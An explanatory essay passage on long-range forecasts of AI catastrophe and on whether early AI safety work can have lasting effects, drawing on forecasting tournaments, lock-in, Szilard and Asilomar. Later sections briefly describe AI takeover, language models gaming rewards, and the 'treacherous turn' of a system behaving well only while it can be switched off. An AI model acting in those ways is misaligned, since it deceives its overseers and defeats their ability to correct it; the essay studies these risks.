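The sceptics had all taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median forecasts rose steeply as the time horizon lengthened. Extinction here means a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The expert figures come from the roughly 30 experts who specialised in AI.

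| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was 3,800 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. The longer period alone cannot explain so large a rise, so they must have expected the yearly risk to increase. Their medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.007% between 2050 and 2100. The experts' medians imply a much higher yearly risk that falls slightly after 2050, from about 0.05% to 0.04%.

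After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had previously put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When they assumed AGI, their median estimate for human extinction rose to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and their estimate for 2200 was only slightly higher, at 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore a little over twice the superforecasters' for 2200, assuming AGI, compared with about nine times in the original forecasts for 2100.

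Much, but not all, of the original disagreement therefore seems to be about timing. Superforecasters still gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving for at least 130 years after AGI. Many of them were sceptical about extinction in the far future as well as the near term, although their figures don't measure the risk of takeovers that people survive.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups in the tournament also did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

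### Newer forecasts

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. It sometimes repeats a question to see how opinions have changed, as it did in the wave described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

In the ninth wave, which covered catastrophic risk, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The experts put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

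AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35% and 5% for a similar event. AI has since improved much faster than most of them expected, yet the newer figure for 2050 is less than half the old one. The panel has different members and the wording may not match, so this does not show that anyone became less worried. But it is evidence that experts in general do not now share Christiano's alarm. He puts the risk of a takeover within a year at around 10%, far above their estimates, though a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity.

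### Effects of wording

Small changes in a question can move a long-range forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% by 2047. Others estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so one would expect similar dates, but these were 69 years apart. The survey is too old to be a guide to current timelines, but a reader's idea of what AI researchers believed would have depended heavily on which of the two questions they saw.

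Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. Experienced forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but many of the sceptics' estimates are in the range that people find hardest to interpret.

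The wording of the institute's expert panel survey has also been disputed. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. A critic objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious and left no option for panellists who expected less. It included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs of up to eight hours and household robots that could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" allowed for slower progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

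Since 2025, AI has improved faster than almost everyone forecast, so this objection looks weaker for mental work than it did then, but not for work that needs robots.

A second, more damaging objection was that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the panellists had predicted shares of a vote. Someone who was 51% sure that the whole panel would choose "rapid" could reasonably have answered either 51% or 100%. The institute accepted the objection and changed its report in December 2025 to give the predicted shares.

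### How far can anyone trust these numbers?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved much sooner. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite research showing that experts can beat simple extrapolation 25 years ahead on some subjects, though with far less accuracy than over two years. Nobody has a forecasting record spanning 77 years, let alone a thousand. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that feedback is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

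The 2022 tournament rewarded people on its long-range questions for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks, and the top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. Their lower estimates could reflect better judgement, but superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

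The adversarial collaboration had only 11 people on each side, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so we cannot infer from its medians what forecasters or AI experts in general believe. Some of the sceptics also held their forecasts loosely, judging by the reasons they gave for revising them. One multiplied the forecast by ten after realising that if the next seven years changed his or her mind, the change would almost certainly be upwards. That person later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

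The concerned group's answers could be just as unstable. One question was what they would conclude if AI killed people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths the second time. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, these events were among the developments that would have worried them most. When they spent about an hour on it, the events would have made the median participant less worried about an existential catastrophe. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

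The best available check on these forecasts is how the tournament's short-range questions turned out. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On the four resolved questions about it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. The largest error concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

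Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

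These mistakes count mainly against the part of the sceptics' case that depends on slow progress. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. A reader who trusts their judgement about danger but not about speed should start closer to 1%. A wrong forecast about a mathematics contest is much weaker evidence that the sceptics are wrong about whether an advanced system would turn against people, or whether people could stop it.

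Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-run risk. The short-range results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

Forecasts by AI models may not help much with this problem. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks, but researchers won't be able to check the models' answers to questions about 2100 any sooner than they can check human forecasts.

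The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, superforecasters would have made another serious error about the speed of AI progress, but this would not show how dangerous AI is.

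## Can actions taken now affect outcomes decades away?

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration saw more risk of severe harm from AI in the 22nd century than in the rest of this one. Someone who agrees with them could still have a reason to act now, but only if the effects lasted until the danger arrived. An effect's persistence is how long it lasts before other events cancel it, and the effects of most actions have very little. A parliament can repeal a law a few years after passing it, and a technique for making today's chatbots safer may be useless once companies build AI differently.

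### How an effect can last

Some laws last because changing them requires broad agreement. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a provision can stay in force long after the majority that wanted it is gone. An ordinary government agency lacks that protection, but its staff will defend it, and so may firms that have already paid to meet its rules.

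Old laws also affect what people can do about problems legislators never imagined. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. He could do so because a 1907 law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

Technical standards last because each user needs to stay compatible with the others. In 1981 engineers published an addressing system for the internet with room for about 4.3 billion addresses. By the 1990s they saw that this was too few and designed a replacement, but much of the internet still uses the old system. Standards for AI hardware could last in the same way. If chipmakers agreed on a method for processors to record how much computing they had done, inspectors decades later could use it to enforce limits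 that governments have not yet agreed.

The effects of research can last even longer, since later researchers can use a result without repeating the work behind it. Companies train today's language models with a method that researchers developed for much smaller neural networks in the 1980s. But even when a discovery remains useful for decades, its discoverer may have made little difference, because someone else might have found it soon afterwards. Early in 1939, physicists in Paris and New York independently discovered, within weeks of each other, that splitting uranium releases neutrons. If either team had stopped work, the world would have learned this at about the same time.

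Some outcomes last because nobody can reverse them. Extinction is the clearest example, and an AI takeover is irreversible by definition. Preventing such an outcome also has a lasting effect, unless a similar one follows soon afterwards.

### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make many more decisions permanent. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at some date, in their sense, if people could not have predicted it accurately before that date but far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. For example, every powerful actor might come to hold values from a narrow range, with almost no chance that any of those values would ever change.

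Institutions have always decayed because their records became corrupted, new members wanted different things, or enemies overthrew them. Finnveden and his coauthors think AGI could remove all three causes.

An institution could store its founders' aims in great detail, perhaps as whole digital minds that it could consult about new situations. It could protect this record by keeping several copies and relying on the version that most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in different places would also prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

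AI systems could then do the institution's work in place of people. If experience changed a system's values, the institution could restart it from an earlier version, or ask an unaltered copy to judge hard cases. An institution that dominated the world could also build enough loyal machines to stop anyone else from getting the weapons to challenge it. The report concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

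The argument assumes that someone solves alignment. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that this is possible with enough time and effort, but acknowledge that nobody has done it. They think that if people fail but keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI would probably rule the world, which would be an AI takeover and just as permanent. They also assume that a single institution, or something like one, becomes dominant, and that no alien civilisation interferes. They are less sure that they have found every way an AI system's values might drift. Above all, they argue only that lock-in would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would choose it.

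Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

If Finnveden and colleagues are right, whatever is in place when lock-in happens could last almost indefinitely. But lock-in would not preserve the effects of present actions before it happens. If AGI arrives in 2076, a law or research programme from 2026 must first survive fifty years of ordinary politics, funding decisions and technical change.

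### How fast effects fade

If an effect loses half its strength every decade, 1/32 of its original strength remains after fifty years. That fraction depends heavily on the rate of decay.

| The effect halves every | Share left after 30 years | Share left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 20 years | 35% | 18% |
| 50 years | 66% | 50% |

The 1/32 could mean that every effort keeps 1/32 of its effect, or that one effort in 32 keeps its full effect and the others lose theirs. The average is the same, but the second case gives a funder a reason to support many different projects.

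Uncertainty about how quickly an effect fades raises the share of it expected to remain. If an effect is equally likely to halve every decade or every fifty years, the expected share left after fifty years is the average of 1/32 and 1/2, or about 27%. Using the average of the two decay rates would give only 12.5%.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses this kind of decay to test longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In his model, someone tries to move the world into a better state and hopes it will stay there. The action stops making a difference once a disaster destroys that state or something else would have brought it about anyway.

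Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a steady average rate of *r* a year. The chance that none has occurred after *t* years is:

e^(−*rt*)

An effect that halves every decade has an *r* of about 0.069, or roughly a 7% chance of cancellation each year.

He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. The health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. To estimate how much the money would reduce extinction risk, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

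If civilisation stays on Earth and produces 600,000 units of value a year, the expected value of the extinction work (each possible value multiplied by its probability, then added up) is approximately:

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000) / *r*

This exceeds one unit only if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 80 million years. If people settle other stars, the future contains much more value, and the extinction work is the better option if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney chose most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. With a more generous estimate of what the money achieves and a civilisation a hundred times as valuable, the extinction work is the better option even if people stay on Earth, provided such events happen less often than about once every 170 years.

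He found that longtermism passes his test for people who simply maximise expected value, because even a small chance of a vast and stable future outweighs the near-term benefits. But on some plausible views of the world, nearly all of that expected value comes from outcomes with minuscule probabilities, and he is not sure that anyone should base decisions on them.

The challenge is much less severe over fifty years. Tarsney's analysis starts a thousand years from now, and the highest rate he considers plausible for his example is about 1% a year. At that rate, 61% of an effect would remain after fifty years. He expects changes to institutions and values to be less lasting than preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo them, or achieve them even if we fail. Most proposals for dealing with a distant AI takeover involve such changes, so the halving example may be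 closer to the truth for them than Tarsney's 1%.

### Cluelessness

An action's lasting effects can turn out to be harmful. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Even a trivial act, such as helping a stranger across the road, can change later history. It delays a few drivers, who get home slightly later and may conceive different children as a result. Nobody can know whether the changes those children make to history will be good or bad.

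Greaves does not find this example very troubling, because we have no more reason to expect a terrible result from helping the stranger than from walking past. The unknown effects therefore cancel out when we calculate expected value.

She finds it harder to dismiss cases with serious arguments on both sides. A charity that gives out mosquito nets saves children's lives, which may also change the size of later populations. There are reasons to think a larger population would be good in the long run and reasons to think it would be bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. We also cannot treat the two sides as exactly equal, because then any small extra benefit would settle the matter, and learning that the nets were slightly cheaper than expected would not resolve anyone's doubts about population.

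Much work on AI safety raises the same difficulty. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably could help prevent a takeover. But it could also make those systems easier to sell, which would bring in money to build more capable systems sooner.

Longtermists usually reply by pointing to actions with one distant effect that is very large and clearly good, such as a lower chance of extinction. Such an action would be a mistake only if its side effects were both enormous and mostly harmful. This reply works best if people can assign precise probabilities to the side effects, as Tarsney assumes, because they can then calculate which option is better even if they are very unsure. Some philosophers think the evidence often supports only a wide range of probabilities. In that case, an action might look good at one end of the range and bad at the other, and the reply would not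 settle whether to take it.

Fifty years is short by the standards of this debate. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore, whom Tarsney quotes, wrote that no rational person would rely on forecasts of an action's effects beyond "a few centuries at most". But people disagree about whether safety research helps even over ten years.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for evidence in two famous attempts to deal with a dangerous technology in advance. She studied Szilard because people cite him as having foreseen nuclear weapons years ahead and reduced the danger.

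In 1933 Leo Szilard realised that if a particle striking an atom made it release two more, a chain reaction could follow. He patented the idea the next year, 11 years before anyone built a nuclear weapon, and warned the British government that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The government had accepted the patent as secret by 1936, according to AI Impacts. Szilard also proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

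Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. He did not know that uranium atoms could split, and he planned to begin his experiments with the wrong elements. Wellerstein told Grace that there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's conclusions, calls the purpose of the patent unclear. It may have been meant to keep the technology secret or to interest the military, but it did neither.

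After chemists and physicists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, Szilard tried again to keep research secret. By the following spring he had persuaded his colleagues at Columbia University to delay a paper on the neutrons that uranium releases. Niels Bohr and physicists in Britain and Washington agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. He also believed, wrongly, that the American press had already revealed the important result.

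In April 1939, Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to cooperate, so one refusal defeated it.

He had more success in 1940. The Columbia physicists found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor, and their department's senior physicist persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy also kept the finding from British and French allies, who stayed with deuterium too.

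Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She was also sceptical about his best-known action, the 1939 letter with Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to nuclear weapons. The letter led to a small advisory committee, but according to Wellerstein, similar committees would probably have appeared without it, and the American bomb programme accelerated because of a British report in 1941.

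Nobody planned the most persistent result of Szilard's campaign. The physicists' voluntary censorship became government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

Szilard's patent shows that someone can identify a danger a decade ahead and still be unable to do much about it. His efforts in 1939 and 1940 came only five or six years before the bomb, when the mechanism was known and war was close. Neither is a direct test of acting thirty or fifty years early.

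### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had more success in organising themselves in the 1970s. New methods let them combine DNA from almost any two organisms, and some feared they might create dangerous microbes, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in certain experiments, and everyone complied. Scientists from around the world met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where they replaced the pause with safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

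The conference is a poor example of preparing for a distant danger. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found almost no sign that the participants were acting on risks they expected fifteen or more years later. The experiments they feared were already possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that they had spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with existing ones. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, which were more like long-term concerns.

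The feared organisms also turned out to be almost harmless. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known this, but a precaution against an unlikely disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster would never have happened. Grace thought the guidelines would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, though probably less than people believed. One precaution was to use a strain of bacteria that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory, but the strain was hardier than its designers thought.

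Despite this, the guidelines still existed in some form forty years later, although regulators had relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes, and the conference forced them to learn. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* traces the Biosafety Levels, which laboratories worldwide use to classify dangerous organisms, to the discussions at Asilomar. In *Taking responsibility*, J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) considers the conference's main legacy to be the model of scientists regulating themselves, rather than any specific rule.

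Asilomar is therefore evidence that a standard can last for decades, but not that people can design one for a danger decades away. It also had at least one side effect that may have been harmful. Baltimore thought worry about weapons made with the new methods had probably drawn attention away from natural organisms, which he still considered more suitable as weapons.

### Warnings that bring the danger closer

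Early warnings about AI may have unintentionally helped to create the companies that are now trying to build superintelligence. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who feared superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and would be immensely powerful. In his account, some entrepreneurs accepted both claims and decided to build it themselves, which led to the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories.

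He expects governments to react the same way. He thinks that if activists convince the United States that AI will decide the future, the government will develop AI for military purposes instead of stopping its development. He also says the activists cannot explain why slower development would lead to greater care.

The best reply to his account of the past is that somebody would probably have built these systems anyway. Researchers at Google designed the transformer to improve tasks such as machine translation, and large technology companies had obvious commercial reasons to invest in AI. The warnings may have changed which companies led the field more than what the field could do. Wellerstein doubted the importance of Einstein's letter for the same reason.

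This reply weakens the charge but does not refute it. OpenAI released ChatGPT before its competitors had released anything similar, and its reception persuaded them to move faster. If the warnings brought powerful AI forward by even two or three years, that could do serious harm by leaving safety researchers less time. Anyone who takes credit for the early warnings has to count this effect too, although nobody can measure it with confidence.

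A better answer to the claim that slower development has no benefit is that technical safety research accumulates, so extra years can help even if politicians do nothing useful with them. In a forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter argued, much as Ord does, that a slower pace would leave more time to learn from smaller disasters.

If Landau-Taylor is right, the early warnings had very large effects more than a decade later, which would make it hard to argue that nothing done early can matter. But it would illustrate Greaves's worry, because the people who gave the warnings could have foreseen both more caution and more investment but had no reliable way of telling which effect would be greater.

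### What makes early action last?

Tarsney lists four conditions for influencing the distant future: the change must be important, achievable and persistent, and the world must be unlikely to reach the same state without the attempt. Szilard's patent achieved too little, and the world would probably have reached the same state without the letter to Roosevelt.

An effect is also more likely to last if somebody has a continuing reason to maintain it. Biologists who wanted government money had to follow the Asilomar guidelines, and a permanent committee could revise them. Szilard's 1939 agreement relied on the goodwill of competing scientists, who could each gain by publishing first. An AI treaty with inspectors and a budget would be more likely to last than a promise by today's company executives, most of whom will have retired by 2060.

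Early work must also remain useful if the technology turns out differently than expected. Training in laboratory safety was useful even though the feared microbes proved harmless, while Szilard's original plans for a chain reaction were useless once physicists understood fission. Safety methods that rely on the readable reasoning Ord values may not work on whatever replaces language models. Better ways to detect whether any learning system is hiding its aims might apply to most future machines. But such general work is harder to do now, because researchers have less chance to test it on the machines that matter.

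A modest reduction in risk may delay disaster only briefly if a single failure is enough to cause it. Grace gives the example of microbes that escape from a laboratory about once a month. Precautions that halve the chance of an escape would halve the harm from a microbe that causes stomach aches, but if the microbe could destroy civilisation, the same precautions would delay that outcome by only about a month. Precautions against an AI takeover would likewise need either to make failure very rare or to last until people found better ones.

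Effects need not fade at a fixed rate if people renew them. A research field that starts with 32 members and loses half of them every decade has one left after fifty years if it recruits nobody. If everyone who remains trains one successor each decade, the field still has 32 members, some of whom may know far more than its founders did. But somebody has to pay for the training throughout those fifty years. Benson-Tilsen complains that funders who expect AGI within a decade give nothing to slower projects, which is one way such a field could die out before anyone needs it.

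## Should work on a distant risk start now or wait?

A person can believe that an AI takeover is possible, and that early work on it might last long enough to help, but still think this decade is too early to start. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this view in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with trying to prevent overpopulation on Mars. People might live on Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and pollution there might be killing them, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He thought evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away. Ng added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" when he repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*.

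Distance alone would not be a reason to wait if there were something useful to do in the meantime, so the comparison depends on Ng's further claim that there is nothing. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng had no objection to committees studying the question but did not want to be on one.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has made a much more detailed case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave two reasons to put off work on almost any future problem. People will know more about it later, and anyone who saves their money in the meantime will have more to spend. He thinks people who want to start early have to show that AI is an exception.

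Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field to study nuclear war, but its members would have had nothing to work with. He thinks it makes sense to build a field only shortly before anyone needs it. In 2019 he expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several.

Engineers can prepare for accidents that have never happened, but they need detailed plans to do it. When they design a nuclear plant, they go through the plans and ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or a strut broke. In Hanson's view, an abstract idea of a future machine isn't detailed enough for this. Most technologies also go wrong on a small scale first. A car crash kills only a few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them.

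Hanson accepts that waiting would be a mistake if one system might suddenly improve so fast that nobody could influence it afterwards. Any useful work would have to be done before that happened, and since nobody could predict the date, it would have to start now. He considers such a sudden improvement unlikely because most innovation consists of many small advances. Suppose the expected wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it could arrive in a single leap at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%, which he agrees is high enough to act on. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take roughly 200 years, and the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero.

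Even then, he would keep some people working on the subject to follow the progress of AI and tell everyone else when to start. He thought a dozen might be enough and a hundred probably would be.

This plan needs a signal that people can recognise. Hanson suggested asking experienced researchers which problems AI still could not handle, and tracking how automated American jobs had become. By December 2026 the first indicator had changed enormously but, judging by productivity figures, the second had changed much less. Given this evidence, two members of Hanson's tracking group could disagree about whether to raise the alarm.

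In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) complained that people in the debate had not engaged with him for years, but his argument had drawn a long series of replies in 2019.

### Can money make up for lost time?

Those replies appeared under Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). Dai, a computer engineer, wrote it in response to a blog post in which Hanson said a sudden leap by one system was still the main reason to worry about AI now. The commenter who defended waiting was almost certainly Hanson, because he explained what he had meant by a phrase in the blog post. He wrote that solving a problem is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". If so, a large effort after the first warnings could replace a small one that began decades earlier.

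Other commenters doubted that research works this way. One compared the problem to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. Another pointed out that adding programmers to a software project speeds it up very little, because people can divide the work only so far. But the same commenter thought that if the solution needs one breakthrough that a small team could make, ten independent teams have roughly ten times the chance of making it.

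Dai questioned whether waiting would save anything. If a researcher does nothing today, that does not give the field an extra researcher in 2050. A funder can invest money for later, but once the warnings are clear there will probably be plenty of money and too few qualified people to spend it on. Dai also thought the safest approaches might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected the useful work to begin once people could see the actual machines.

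Those who favour waiting could add that later researchers will have far better AI to help them. This would make their work more productive, provided they could trust the AI. The argument is probably stronger now than in 2019, when AI could do very little research.

### How long would preparation take?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng directly in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, arguing that when to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know how long they would need.

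Suppose a danger is 40 years away, and preparing for it could take 5, 20 or 50 years, all equally likely. People who start now will be ready in two cases out of three. If they wait 25 years, they will have 15 left and be ready in only one.

Now suppose better tools arrive after 25 years and double the speed of the work. People who waited will be ready in two cases out of three, since the 20-year job will take them ten years. People who started at once will be ready in all three, because they will be halfway through the 50-year job when the tools arrive and will finish the rest in another 12 and a half years. Better tools therefore make waiting the safer choice only if the early work is also useless or not worth the resources it takes.

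Russell's asteroid example leaves out that possibility. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and engineers would know what they had to move, but nobody knows what a dangerous AI system in 2069 would look like. The example shows that a distant date alone doesn't justify delay, but not that anyone can do useful work on AI now.

He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He compared that effort to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

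The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio applied the point about preparation to government in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argued that people who expect AGI only after many decades should not wait to regulate it, because laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away.

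Preparation can be much faster when a profession agrees on the danger. The Asilomar biologists had safety guidelines about seven months after calling for a pause. But they controlled the experiments themselves, whereas Bengio was thinking of agreements between rival governments and companies, which would probably take longer.

### Can anyone study machines that do not exist?

Scott Alexander argued for early research in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was more than 95% confident that humanity would eventually build AI far beyond human ability if it survived long enough, and that humanity's existence would then depend on the AI's goals. But he was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015 and should begin then.

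His readers had objected that early advice about AI could one day look silly. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, they said, he might have recommended keeping punch cards in a locked box.

Alexander replied that the aim was to understand problems that would affect machines of many possible designs, and that nobody was proposing to write the code for a conscience and install it in a machine in 2075. One of his examples was that a system that learns by seeking reward may find a way to obtain the reward without doing what its designers wanted, much as a drug gives a person pleasure that evolution had attached to food or sex. Another was a system that calculates expected value, which a stranger might control by promising it an absurdly large reward.

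Developers now train language models partly with rewards, and the models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. The stranger with the absurd promise has been much less of a problem so far. Alexander's first example suggests that people can identify some dangers well before the machines exist, but the second shows how easily they can pick dangers that may not matter for a long time.

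He opposed leaving all the work to later researchers, partly because AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond. He also thought that 25 years, the typical wait for human-level AI in a survey of researchers at the time, was short for hard problems. Philosophers, for example, had been discussing Pascal's Wager, an early version of the puzzle about absurdly large rewards, for 345 years.

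His remaining reason is an objection to Hanson's plan to learn from small failures. A weak system may behave well because people can switch it off, then behave very differently once they cannot. Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. If it happened, years of tests on weaker machines would have given people false confidence, and only someone who understood the problem in advance would have known what to look for.

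### Planning one stage at a time

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. They do not rule out very powerful AI after that, but they decline to plan for it now. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They think people will be better able to anticipate the next stage once the present one is well under way.

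The argument for waiting depends on the next stage of AI arriving slowly enough for people to see it coming. Its proponents acknowledge this, and they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. They also recommend making society more resilient, which is a form of early preparation that does not require anyone to predict the next AI system.

The AI Futures Project noted that they had given no dates. It took the gap between industrialisation and electrification, about 50 to 100 years, as a guess at the delay they had in mind, and argued that even a wait of that length would not justify doing nothing. It listed four problems that people now wish earlier generations had dealt with:

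- too few nuclear power stations to help limit climate change
- the US federal debt, which had reached $36 trillion
- bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics
- too few houses in major cities

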